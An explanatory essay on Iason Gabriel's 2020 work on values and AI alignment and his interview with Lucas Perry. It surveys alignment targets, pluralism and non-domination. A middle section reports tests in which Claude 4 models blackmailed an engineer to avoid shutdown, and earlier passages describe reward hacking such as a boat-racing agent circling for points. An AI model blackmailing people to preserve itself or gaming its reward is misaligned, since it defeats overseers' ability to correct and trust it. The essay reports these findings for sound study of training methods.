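# Lucas Perry's 2020 interview with Iason Gabriel on values and AI alignment

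## The interview and the link between engineering and values

Value alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human values. In 2020 the political theorist Iason Gabriel argued that this task belongs to moral and political philosophy as well as to engineering, and that engineers cannot leave the philosophy until afterwards. Gabriel made the argument in a journal article, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), and in a conversation of nearly two hours with Lucas Perry. Perry hosted the AI Alignment Podcast for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The episode, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), came out on 3 September, four weeks before the journal put the article online.

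Gabriel was then a Senior Research Scientist in the Ethics Research Team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He had a doctorate in political theory from Oxford, where he had been a Fellow in Politics at St John's College, and had worked for the United Nations in post-conflict environments for several years. He appears in the 2026–27 speakers' list of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* as a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind and leader of its Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team.

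Gabriel told Perry that he wrote the paper to bring machine learning researchers together with moral and political philosophers. He wanted the researchers to notice that the choice of values raises questions of its own, and the philosophers to see AI as a subject worth their time.

### The technical and the normative question

Gabriel takes his definition of the goal from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and divides it into a technical question and a normative one. The technical question is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them. Gabriel's examples of technical failures include chatbots that began promoting abusive content once the public could talk to them, and reward hacking, in which a system finds an ingenious way to score well that its designers never intended. The normative question is which values, or whose, designers ought to build in.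 Even a complete answer to the technical question would not settle the normative one, since a system can reliably act on bad principles.

Perry asked why the division had no third part for politics and governance, given the worry that developers will race one another. Gabriel replied that the politics depends on the kind of AI one has in mind. Some people imagine a human parliament or another central body that settles disagreements and gives the system clear advice. Others imagine many systems, each with its own human interlocutor, or systems that must weigh competing values themselves. These possibilities would require different political institutions, and he treated the choice among them as open.

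The difficulty of the normative question also depends on how much one wants from alignment. Minimalist alignment means tying a system to some plausible scheme of human values and keeping it safe, so as to avoid very bad outcomes. Maximalist alignment means realising the best scheme of values across a society or the whole world. Gabriel agrees with the minimalists that optimising for almost any single measure could turn out badly for people. But he thinks alignment may eventually have to go further, because a system can be safe and reliable and still be far from what is best. He adds in the interview that the richer the vision of human flourishing, the more it matters that people endorse it collectively and can justify it from a variety of viewpoints. The paper's definition does not include this condition.

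### The simple thesis

Gabriel tells Perry that most technologies are not "value agnostic". He makes the same point in the paper against what he calls the "simple thesis", the view that engineers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets them load whatever values they like later. People who hold this view can accept both questions but think that they come one after the other, and some also infer that the philosophy can wait.

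His case against the thesis runs through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that he considered particularly promising for advanced AI. A reinforcement learning system, or agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, its environment returns a number (the reward), and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour so as to raise the total. The designer does not write instructions for each situation. The agent's sole objective is to make the expected value of

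r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

as large as possible, where each r is the reward at one step and "expected" means averaged over the ways an uncertain world might turn out.

If each r stands for the amount of happiness in the world at that step, the agent's objective becomes very nearly that of act utilitarianism, the theory that one should always do whatever will produce the most future happiness across all creatures that can feel. Gabriel notes that some researchers even include maximising expected utility in their definition of an ideal agent. He infers that engineers will probably find it easier to align such agents with theories of this form than with the alternatives.

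Rights are hard to encode as rewards. Gabriel cites the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Robert Nozick, on whose accounts a right rules out doing certain things to a person, even for a larger total benefit. A designer can attach a penalty to violating a right, but an agent that adds up rewards will still violate it whenever the other rewards outweigh the penalty. In a footnote, Gabriel considers constrained optimisation, in which the agent maximises reward within fixed limits. Designers then have to specify the limits completely in advance, and the agent tends to respect them only approximately. He also mentions a proposal for an "ethical governor", a component that checks an agent's final outputs against moral constraints.

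Under Kantian ethics, an agent must examine its reason for acting and ask whether that reason could hold for everyone. In 2020 Gabriel judged that most artificial agents were far from able to handle reasons in this way. Virtue ethics, which he discusses with Perry, identifies the right action as the one that shows certain qualities of character, and these depend too much on context to be captured in a simple formula. Even satisficing, which requires only that people have enough of some good, is hard to reconcile with an agent that maximises. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed a roughly satisficing design, the "quantilizer", which is potentially indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes.

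Reinforcement learning's resemblance to utilitarianism is only weak evidence that other moral theories would be harder to implement. An agent maximises whatever reward the designer specifies, and the designer could reward keeping promises instead of producing happiness. Rights are still harder to implement reliably, because the designer has to express every one of them in the reward or the constraints and hope that the agent finds no gaps, while a utilitarian needs a single good measure, though that is also hard to find. Gabriel claims no more than this, and he told Perry that a lot of it was conjecture because nobody had really tried to build a full utilitarian or Kantian agent. He also keeps part of the simple thesis as a goal, since he thinks it would be good to have technology that is compatible with many moral outlooks, but engineers may have to aim for it deliberately.

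### Could a happiness maximiser learn the rest?

Perry doubted that the starting point mattered so much. Calculating which action produces the most happiness by thinking only about happiness is impossibly difficult, so human consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, fall back on duties and virtues. He suggested that an agent with happiness as its goal might do the same. Training would push it to include those other moralities in its model of the world because they make its main task easier.

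Gabriel found the conjecture very interesting and said it implies that collective welfare is the core driver of moral inquiry. He said this might be plausible from an evolutionary point of view, but other parts of morality do not seem to rest on pleasure, and he was not sure that an agent starting there would ever arrive at a morality of rights. When Perry asked for examples, Gabriel named human dignity, the wellbeing of future generations and animal welfare. He acknowledged that utilitarians have sophisticated theories about fairness and side constraints, but he thought most opinion held that a moral theory will not protect such things adequately if it values them only for what they contribute to human happiness.

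Gabriel's examples are not equally strong. A utilitarian, as he defines the term in the paper, counts every sentient creature, present and future, and so already cares directly about animals and later generations. Those two examples count only against an agent that maximises *human* happiness. Dignity is harder for Perry to answer. An agent that respects people because doing so usually serves its goals has a reason to stop when it doesn't, and it will find more such occasions as it gets better at prediction.

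### Learning from examples, and the is-ought distinction

If a moral theory is so awkward to write into a reward, designers might let the system learn morality from examples instead. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system receives a record of behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. Gabriel considers two forms of this. A system could learn good conduct from a moral expert, much as a robotic arm can learn a movement from a skilled operator, or it could extract values from the behaviour of very large numbers of people. He also considers a related method, in which designers would run many agents in a simulated social world and repeatedly select those that appear most moral.

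Gabriel argues that none of these methods removes the normative question. Somebody still has to pick the expert, decide whose behaviour goes into the data and whether to leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists, and choose a standard for "most moral" in the simulated world. He gives Perry the example of an agent that is to be fair, humble and wise. If nobody can specify those qualities in advance, the agent needs a training set, and whoever compiles it has to answer the question of values.

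This rests on the is-ought distinction, which philosophers trace to David Hume and which holds that facts alone do not settle what anyone ought to do. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel imagines a study of the whole world's moral beliefs that finds agreement on certain axioms. One could still ask whether everyone was right, and he thinks history may well contain a global consensus that turned out to be mistaken. He still calls such studies very valuable resources and says it is hard to think where else moral theorising would begin.

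Perry said that data sets consist of facts, and that choosing between them takes some first principle that leads from facts to values. He offered one that he attributes to the writer Sam Harris, that we should avoid the worst possible misery for everyone. Gabriel did not reject it but saw no need to start so defensively. He thought one could begin with richer ideas that already have wide and considered support, such as that sentient life matters, that suffering is therefore bad, and that fairness has to reflect people's equal moral standing. People can then give reasons for preferring one set of ideas to another, though he expects those who deliberate freely to keep disagreeing. He agreed with Perry that present-day morality probably contains mistakes, and that designers should not tie AI too closely to it.

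Perry pointed out that Harris doubts the is-ought distinction is as significant as philosophers claim, then sketched a view on which the problem nearly disappears. If suffering is bad by nature, a being that understands suffering may already know what to aim for. Gabriel answered that "pain is bad" is already a normative claim, so someone who reasons from it to "we should not promote pain" is deriving one value from another rather than from purely descriptive premises. He thought such arguments were very strong against people who deny that there is moral truth or who make it relative, but quite compatible with Hume. The same answer applies to Harris's axiom, which already contains a "should".

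A committed naturalist would object that the badness of pain is itself one of the facts. The dispute changes little for someone assembling training data, because on either view a record of what people do or believe is not yet a record of what is good. Gabriel did not see the distinction between facts and values as a difficulty to overcome. People argue about values, combine the results with empirical data and judge what to do, and he called that "a really satisfactory state of affairs".

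### The claim and later training

In 2020 Gabriel had few systems on which to test these ideas. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published experiments that come close to such a test. The company trains Claude towards a written constitution that describes how Claude should act and why. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that safety training at the time, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat, had not adequately covered situations where a model acts on its own with software tools.

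They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a temptation much like those in the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts in which the assistant still resisted but was more likely to reason openly about its ethics and values. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

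In another dataset, which looked quite unlike the test, the *user* faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice, about a twenty-eighth of the largest dataset of temptations, produced the same improvement, and the resulting model also did best on overall misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Training on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In separate runs on a smaller class of model, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

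The direct training on temptations similar to those in the test did not carry over in this way. It improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on audits the researchers had held back. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had gone through such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

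These results support the general part of Gabriel's claim, that the way engineers build a system influences the values it ends up with. Two datasets that show the same good conduct can produce models with different dispositions. The specific part, that reinforcement learning leans towards utilitarianism, remains as untested as it was in 2020, because Kutasov and colleagues did not compare the effort of training one model on utilitarian lines with that of training another to respect rights. One of Gabriel's examples is out of date. He thought reasons were beyond most artificial agents, but here the training material that spelled out reasons worked much better than demonstrations alone. Whether a model acts *from* those reasons, as a Kantian would require, is a separate question, and the researchers admit that they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work.

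The support is firmer on the choice of data. Most of the advice dataset's effect came from a last step, in which Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed each exchange against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without that step and about 1% with it. The examples worked because somebody had already decided what a good answer looks like, which is where Gabriel said the normative question would arise.

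*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the simple thesis. After general pre-training and before alignment training, Li and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, a text that describes how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the specification. This gives the simple thesis some support, since changing the documents changed the values. But the values were introduced partway through training and changed the effect of the training that followed, so the method doesn't much resemble a finished technical solution to which values are added afterwards.

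The thesis also assumes that loading works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), of the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He says the team's work is needed partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. His update came out in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published encouraging results. The two accounts are consistent if some kinds of training generalize well but researchers cannot yet predict which ones will.

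## Six things an AI system could be aligned with

Before choosing values for an AI system, people need to decide whether it should follow values or something else. Gabriel points out that people often use the word "value" to mean quite different things. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wanted machines to have the purpose "which we really desire". In 2017 Perry's institute issued the Asilomar AI Principles, which state that an AI system's goals should match human values. Some machine learning researchers write instead about the user's intentions. A person's desires, values and intentions can point to different actions, so Gabriel lists six possible targets for alignment and asks where each would go wrong.

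In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel used a film recommender to show how much the choice matters. He described four versions, which serve the viewer's present tastes, the person they would like to be, their interests, and their capacity for moral judgement. He did not match these to the six targets. This report adds the matching below and any versions of the recommender not credited to him.

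### Instructions and intentions

If an AI system is aligned with *instructions*, "the agent does what I instruct it to do". The risk is excessive literalism, which Gabriel illustrates with a story he takes from Stuart Russell, in which King Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, and it does. Similarly, a recommender that took a request for "something short" literally might offer the same thirty-second trailer every evening. Researchers saw a related problem when they trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to go round in circles for ever, which earned a high score without finishing the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Gabriel warns that even an almost correct proxy could be disastrous at its optimum, since an agent that maximises a measure hard enough may reach cases where raising it no longer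 serves the goal.

Few developers have wanted AI systems that only obey instructions. *Desired behaviors*, an article on alignment as a new ethical principle, quotes OpenAI researchers who in 2022 contrasted predicting the next word with following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely", which requires more than just obeying them.

An agent aligned with *expressed intentions* does what the person means, which avoids the problem of taking instructions too literally. If a viewer asks for something short, the recommender infers that the viewer has to get up early and finds a complete story under ninety minutes. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to put a lot of effort into this. He expects it to be hard, because a system may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning.

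But an intention, as Gabriel describes it to Perry, is a partly filled-out plan that commits someone to an end. A powerful system will face choices that the plan does not cover, perhaps too quickly for anyone to direct it, and will then need some default idea of the right thing to do. Sometimes the intention itself refers to morality, as when a person asks for whatever is best for everyone. A system can also perfectly understand an intention that is foolish, self-destructive or malicious, and so could help a viewer choose a film to humiliate a guest.

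### Revealed and informed preferences

Under *revealed preferences*, a system infers from a person's behaviour what they are trying to achieve and then helps them achieve it. The data are accessible, the system can respond in real time, and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. Gabriel's first recommender, which supplies fun, stimulating, low-quality content that keeps people hooked and feeling good, comes closest to this. Perry thought YouTube and Facebook were rudimentary systems of this kind, and lamented the years of life people had wasted on them.

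The inference is harder than it looks. Suppose a viewer picks a thriller over a documentary every night. Any reward function r with

r(thriller) ≥ r(documentary)

makes that choice optimal, including one that gives every film the same reward and so explains nothing. Andrew Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy": many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The system must also assume something about how well the viewer pursues her own goals, because the same record fits a woman who loves thrillers and a woman who means to watch the documentary and gives in each night. Gabriel says that it may be impossible to make reliable inferences without controversial assumptions about human rationality. Observation also reveals little about preferences in rare situations such as emergencies, where mistakes could matter a great deal.

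Even if a system could infer people's preferences perfectly, that would not explain why it should act on them. Ignorance, addiction and a tendency to overvalue the immediate future can lead people to want things that harm them. People also have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality, and some want to see others fail painfully. Preferences adapt to circumstances too. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that someone who has known only misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than a more fortunate person. For example, a recommender might stop offering university lectures to a viewer who never opens them, inferring that she has no interest, when in fact she has concluded that lectures are for other people.

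Even so, the field kept relying on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the dominant practice as "preferentist". On this approach, preferences adequately represent human values, rationality consists in satisfying them as far as possible, and AI should follow the preferences of one or more people. The paper challenges all three claims. Gabriel mostly objects to the third, and his objection would hold even if the first two were true.

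*Informed preferences*, which Gabriel calls "ideal preferences" in the interview, are what a person would want if they were rational and well informed. Perry said he hired people for some hours each week to tell him where he might be acting in misinformed or self-harming ways, and he suggested that therapy or counselling could help people form such preferences. Aligning an AI with informed preferences avoids many errors that come from bad information and poor reasoning. Gabriel's second recommender does something similar by serving second-order desires, which are desires about what sort of person to be. It starts showing art-house films to a viewer who would like to be highbrow. Second-order desires can still differ from informed preferences, since someone can wish to be highbrow for reasons they would reject if they were better informed.

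To find informed preferences, a system has to correct the ones it observes, and somebody has to design the correction. The designer faces an old dispute over whether rationality applies to ends or only to means. According to Hume, a person could be fully informed and reason perfectly and still want almost anything, including something ruinous. If he is right, aligning AI with informed preferences leaves harmful and malicious preferences in place. Immanuel Kant, Derek Parfit and Sen hold, in various forms, that a rational person must also choose worthwhile ends. On their view, it would be irrational to spend one's life counting the blades of grass in a field while neglecting one's health and relationships. This view could exclude ruinous aims, but philosophers who accept it disagree about which ends reason requires.

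Perry noticed that people tend to divide over what rationality is along the same lines as they do over moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Anti-realists usually see reasoning as a way to reach goals one already has. Gabriel agreed, and added that a thorough anti-realist has to stop talking about reasons. On his account, such a person could not say that anyone has a reason to avoid heinous acts, and could only ask "Wouldn't it be nice" if things were otherwise. That claim is too strong, because many anti-realists do talk about reasons, which they base on what people care about. But Gabriel's practical conclusion does not depend on it. He thinks alignment proposals can satisfy both camps, as long as nobody waits for the camps to settle what rationality is.

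### Well-being, and what it leaves out

Gabriel next considers an AI system aligned with a person's *interests or well-being*, which would do what is best for them, "objectively speaking". Some philosophers reduce well-being to pleasant experience or satisfied desire, but Gabriel says the most widespread accounts include goods that researchers can assess more objectively, such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. He draws on the capability approach of Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which measures how well people live by what they are able to do and be. People across cultures broadly agree on such lists, and Gabriel argues they disagree much less about well-being than about rationality. When Perry asked about basic needs such as food, shelter and safety, Gabriel said an account built on them would be quite similar.

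His third recommender teaches the viewer skills and might suggest cooking or self-improvement programmes. Letting the viewer go to bed can serve its goal, which was not true of the earlier versions. An AI system with this target would not help people harm themselves, and if it considered everyone's interests it would be less likely to harm others. Gabriel therefore treats avoiding damage to human interests as a rough boundary condition for acceptable AI, alongside safety. He told Perry that well-being was "a good proximate goal".

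Aligning AI with people's interests is incomplete as a goal because what benefits someone can still be wrong. Gabriel's paper gives the examples of theft, which may benefit the thief, and punishing an innocent scapegoat, which may benefit a whole society by preventing violence. A system that pursued total well-being would also need a rule for trading one person's interests against another's. Gabriel told Perry that they had almost arrived at "a kind of utilitarian AI via the backdoor".

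The interview adds animals, future generations, fair distribution and the natural world to the list of things that well-being might leave out. As with the happiness maximiser, animals and future generations are included once every sentient creature counts. Perry proposed this and Gabriel thought it worthwhile, though it also requires a theory of how to compare welfare across time. Counting more creatures does not ensure fairness or protect rights. It also leaves out the natural world's own value if, as Gabriel suggests, nature has value apart from what it does for any sentient being.

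### Values as a container for the rest

Gabriel's last target is *values*, meaning that the agent does what morality requires, "as defined by the individual or society". He does not think designers must first find out whether objective values exist. In practice, an AI system can only follow somebody's beliefs about value. Those beliefs may be worth following because they track moral facts. Shared moral beliefs also help people cooperate, and following them would usually keep a system from malicious goals.

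Moral principles are attractive mainly because they can determine when a system should follow each of the other targets. Gabriel's model is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. A system built this way would follow the user's directions within fixed limits. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are nested in a similar way. A robot must obey orders unless doing so would harm a human, and it may protect itself only when neither rule forbids it. Principles can also cover justice, rights, animals, people not yet born and nature, which the narrower targets miss or handle badly.

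Mill's principle shows how one target can include another, but it does not include all of them. A recommender that followed it would refuse to help a viewer humiliate the guest, but would keep serving him junk until four in the morning because that harms only him. Protecting his sleep would require a further principle about when the system may override a person's choice for their own good. Gabriel's fourth recommender tries to improve the viewer's capacity for moral decisions by offering material on questions such as factory farming and climate change. A morally aligned recommender might do this, though leaving people's moral capacities alone might equally be the moral choice.

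Values come out ahead of the other targets partly because Gabriel has specified them least. An agent that does what it ought to do is well aligned almost by definition, and the hard part is working out what it ought to do. Gabriel acknowledges this and lists several reasonable candidates: a principle that promotes everyone's interests with priority for the worst-off, an ideal of virtue, and an ethic of mutual recognition and human relationships, which he compares to the African tradition of Ubuntu. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still criticizes work on alignment for leaving moral values undefined or under-specified.

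Agreeing on a list of principles does not settle what to do when they clash. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two datasets in which annotators judged which of an AI model's answers was better. The paper calls the latitude annotators have in these judgements "alignment discretion", and shows that they implicitly rank the principles. Asimov's laws are explicitly ranked, and Mill's principle sets a limit that the user's wishes cannot override. If designers supply only an unranked list, the people who label the data end up deciding which principles take priority.

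One shortcut would be to ask the public. Perry hoped that a good list would include concern for every sentient being, wherever and whenever it lives. Gabriel said that he strongly identified with this but that many people do not share it. He cited the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which players chose whom a driverless car should hit when it could not spare everyone. He said that nearly all players wanted the car to kill fewer people, but that in many parts of the world they also valued the lives of affluent people above those of poor people. A system that followed their answers would reproduce this prejudice.

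His recollection is broadly right. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported a strong preference for saving more lives and a weaker one for saving people of higher social status. The preference for status tended to be stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Players chose between characters such as executives and homeless people, so the game measured attitudes to status and not only to wealth. The players were volunteers, not a representative sample of any country. The result still illustrates the is-ought distinction well, since even a representative survey could not make the prejudice right.

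This is a problem for Gabriel's own definition, because if society defines what the agent ought to do, and society favours the rich, the agent should favour them too. He rejects that conclusion, but he also rejects letting a designer declare the survey's respondents wrong and impose a better theory. He wants principles that people come to endorse after hearing reasons, which neither a poll nor a philosopher can supply alone.

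### One person or many

Gabriel discussed the six targets mainly as they apply to one person with one AI system. He told Perry that a "slightly solipsistic" approach is acceptable in this setting. If the system's actions affect nobody else, it is not clear that morality is involved, and the main choice is between what the person wants and what is good for them. Once many people are affected, the system has to compare their interests. Powerful systems also raise the question of legitimacy, which Gabriel explained as whether people would consent to what the system does and whether they actually have.

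Gabriel and Perry found that "multi-agent alignment" can mean two things. Machine learning researchers usually use it for many AI systems acting in one environment, but Gabriel had been thinking of one system that has to satisfy many people.

The recommender moves from the easy case to the hard one when two people watch together. Even when someone watches alone, the company that built it has a stake, because it may profit from every extra hour of viewing. Gabriel told Perry that one must ask whether a recommender promotes the viewer's goals "or someone else's". LaCroix (2026) builds a theory around this question in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not serve the principal well. An AI system has many principals, including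 developers, users and the people its decisions affect, and it can perform almost perfectly for one group at the expense of another.

LaCroix also identifies a kind of failure that none of Gabriel's six targets addresses. A system may have the right objective and still be misaligned because nobody can monitor or verify what it does. He concludes that institutions have to manage alignment continuously and give affected communities a way to contest decisions.

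### The fair treatment of claims

Developers have also combined targets. In the best-known combination, Amanda Askell and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In Gabriel's terms, a helpful assistant mostly follows the user's intentions, but it also partly serves their informed preferences, because it should redirect ill-informed requests. Harmlessness protects interests. Askell and colleagues justified honesty mainly by its usefulness to people, although it looks like a value in its own right.

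Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, reject both this formula and alignment with intentions. They argue that neither gives adequate guidance to systems that work in many domains and affect several parties. They also think the usual justifications are the wrong kind, because they give too little weight to the need to justify a system to the people it affects, who may hold very different beliefs about value. They propose aligning AI with whatever principles emerge from a fair process, and expect these principles to be more complete and more sensitive to context.

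*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an earlier report by Gabriel, Keeling and many others, describes conflicts that the formula does not resolve. A user's wishes may conflict with their long-term health, and the word "helpful" does not settle which should take priority. An honest answer to one person may expose another's private life. *Helpful, harmless, honest* adds that people interpret the three words differently, within and between communities.

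The 2024 report also gives an earlier version of the idea of claims. An aligned assistant satisfies the moral claims of the relevant parties and does not disproportionately favour one at another's expense. The report considers four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it

- favours the agent over the user or society,
- favours the developer over the user or society,
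- favours the user over society, or society over the user, or
- harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

A recommender system that keeps people awake to sell advertising favours its developer over its user. One that hides lawful films for national security reasons may favour society over the user. The list does not include favouring the user over the developer. It also does not treat the agent's goals as claims, because the report assumes that such assistants have no moral standing.

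Everything then turns on the word "disproportionately". The philosopher John Broome offers an exact rule, which *How to be absolutely fair part I* (2024) sets out. For Broome, a claim is a duty owed to the person herself, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If an amount G is available and person *i* has a claim of strength sᵢ, that person's fair share is

G × sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

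*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, applies Broome's theory of fairness to Gabriel's 2020 approach and argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. In Broome's theory, claims should be met in proportion to their strength. For example, someone who owes one friend 60 pounds and another 30, but has only 45, should pay them 30 and 15.

The 2024 report does not adopt such a rule. It says that proportionality is more than a direct weighing of claims, and that people should judge it by principles that have the right kind of public support. This suits the problem, because a formula for shares is of little use to people who disagree about how strong each claim is. The theory of claims therefore cannot replace a procedure for choosing principles. The report also suggests that weighing may be wrong for some conflicts. If a person has a right to privacy, an assistant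 should respect that right rather than give them a proportionate share of it.

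## Why Gabriel rejects building in one true morality, and Perry's objections

If somebody discovered the correct morality, designers could build it in and would not have to work out how to weigh claims fairly. Gabriel calls this the true moral theory approach. He told Perry that it would make alignment simple as a normative task, though not as a technical one. A single designer could attempt it, or a few moral philosophers who were very confident in their own expertise. Gabriel admits that this picture is stylised, but he argues against the approach in both the interview and the paper.

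### The argument in five steps

Put together from both sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody could be sure of having found the true moral theory.
2. Even someone who had found it, and was justified in believing so, could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone.
3. Building the theory into a powerful AI system would therefore impose it on people who reject it.
4. Justified belief in a theory does not give anyone the right to impose it in this way.
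5. Designers should therefore look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.

Gabriel's paper and his Future of Life Institute interview differ on step 1. In the paper, he claims only that no theory now available is likely to be the whole truth, because every major Western theory either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leaves too much undecided. He stays agnostic about what AI might one day add to moral philosophy. In the interview he goes further and doubts that even a very long inquiry could give anyone the confidence to stop asking "am I right?" He says that many people in history thought they had found the true morality and often went on to do terrible things to others.

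Uncertainty alone would not stop a careful designer, who could spread the risk over several theories. On one proposal, which Gabriel discusses in a footnote, a person gives each theory a probability and rates each option by its average merit across them. Suppose a policy scores +10 if theory A is true and −10 if theory B is. Someone who thinks A 60% likely rates the policy at

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

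and supports it. Someone who thinks A only 40% likely rates it at −2 and opposes it. Gabriel's objection is that these two people still have to convince each other, now about the probabilities.

Gabriel doubts that everyone could come to agree on one morality, because of what the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. People who deliberate without coercion will go on reaching different conclusions about what is good. Gabriel infers that only coercion could produce such agreement.

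Step 3 holds only for systems that people cannot easily avoid. A viewer who dislikes the idea of the good life built into a recommender can switch the recommender off. Gabriel has in mind technology that could reshape the world, and he thinks designers owe people a stronger justification as systems become more powerful and autonomous.

Step 4 applies Gabriel's condition of non-domination, that nobody may impose their values on others through a powerful technology. He defends it by asking us to suppose that somebody alive today already has the true theory, and that we are the ones who refuse to accept it. Anyone who would rather have that person argue with them than overrule them has a reason to accept the condition.

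Non-domination is closely tied to legitimacy, the standing to decide for others. In the paper, Gabriel holds that people's actual endorsement makes a principle binding in a way it otherwise would not be. Weaker AI systems may not need this endorsement, but systems that make decisions for a country or the world may.

The first three steps concern what people can know, whom they can persuade and what a powerful system would do. They do not depend on non-domination, so someone could accept all three and still build the moral theory into the system. Gabriel attributes this position to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whom he reads as saying that people who refuse the truth should be "forced to be free". Someone who holds this view can reject the conclusion in step 5, because it depends on non-domination.

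### An argument for realists and anti-realists

Perry asked whether Gabriel was setting aside the question of whether a true moral theory exists. Gabriel said he was, to some extent, because he wanted an argument that people could accept whatever their answer. Some moral views treat non-domination or human rights as fundamental, and people who hold them will think a shared process is simply right. Others may accept it out of prudence. Gabriel cited the psychologist Joshua Greene, who describes a "tragedy of common sense morality" in which groups with decent but different moral beliefs end up fighting. A moral sceptic can also support a shared process because it would make the world nicer.

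In the transcript, Gabriel's example of such a sceptic is "Richard Routley", who wants a world with human rights, doubts that they have a good philosophical foundation, and would win people over by telling good stories. The name is almost certainly a transcription error for Richard Rorty. Gabriel's paper cites Rorty's 1993 essay *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* for the view that value judgements have no basis in fact, and lists no work by Routley.

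The appeal to prudence is weaker than it looks. A truce benefits people who might lose a fight or suffer badly in winning it. A group with a decisive lead in AI might expect neither, and that is when non-domination matters most. Only moral conviction, or a strong preference for a world without domination, would then hold the group back.

Gabriel doubted that anti-realists would worry much about domination. If "it isn't justified to dominate others" only expresses a dislike, he said, then people can simply build the world they like, with the unpleasant consequence that they may be giving everyone else permission to do the same. Perry argued that anti-realists can still motivate people with reasons while denying that those reasons are moral truths. He suspected that realists and anti-realists behave much the same in practice. Gabriel replied that anti-realists tend to act as though they believe,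 on some level, that there is more to morality than their theory allows.

Perry's argument is stronger than Gabriel's here, and it also serves Gabriel's purpose better. Someone who denies that any moral fact forbids domination isn't permitting it, because permission is itself a moral notion. An anti-realist can still oppose domination wholeheartedly and argue against it in public, which is all Gabriel needs from her.

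### People who refuse to compromise

Perry then raised the case of religious fundamentalists who see advanced AI as playing God and think nobody should build it. Gabriel said this might be a problem for his argument, because some people's beliefs rule out any compromise, so no set of global principles can win everyone's agreement. He added that others may have to impose their values on these people, who are then "in a sense" dominated.

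Gabriel still had to explain why it is permissible to overrule fundamentalists but not anyone else. He tentatively answered that people are entitled not to be dominated as long as they are prepared not to dominate others and accept that everyone has equal moral standing. He acknowledged that this looks like a deep moral claim underlying the talk of pluralism, and he left it for further investigation. Perry compared the problem to Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, which concerns whether a tolerant society must tolerate the intolerant. Perry had earlier mentioned the serial killer Ted Bundy, whom no society would allow to do as he wished, and Gabriel had agreed that some preferences should not count at all.

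The concession weakens Gabriel's position less than it might seem to, because he never claimed to do without a moral premise. In the paper he says openly that his approach starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and he can still argue that this premise is modest enough for people with most moral outlooks to accept. He also told Perry that people who reject human rights are rejecting something that very many others have endorsed on reflection, but this reply is weaker. Gabriel holds that a global consensus can be mistaken, so wide endorsement cannot show that the dissenters are wrong, nor does it mean that they have consented.

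His answer also does not quite fit Perry's example. A believer who thinks advanced AI is sacrilege may have no wish to dominate anyone and may accept that people are equals. By Gabriel's criterion she is entitled to non-domination, yet any decision to build the technology overrules her. Later in the interview he says that people have a right to voice their views on technologies that will affect them, but he does not explain why being heard is enough if she cannot block the decision.

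### A being that knows better

Perry also questioned why anyone should value non-domination. He suggested that people value it for the sake of wellbeing, because humans know too little to run one another's lives well. If so, the objection to domination would not apply to a being that knew enough. He imagined a vast mind, powered by a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy), arriving at an early civilisation like ours and telling everyone what to do, as a parent does with a child. Perry said he would probably submit to it.

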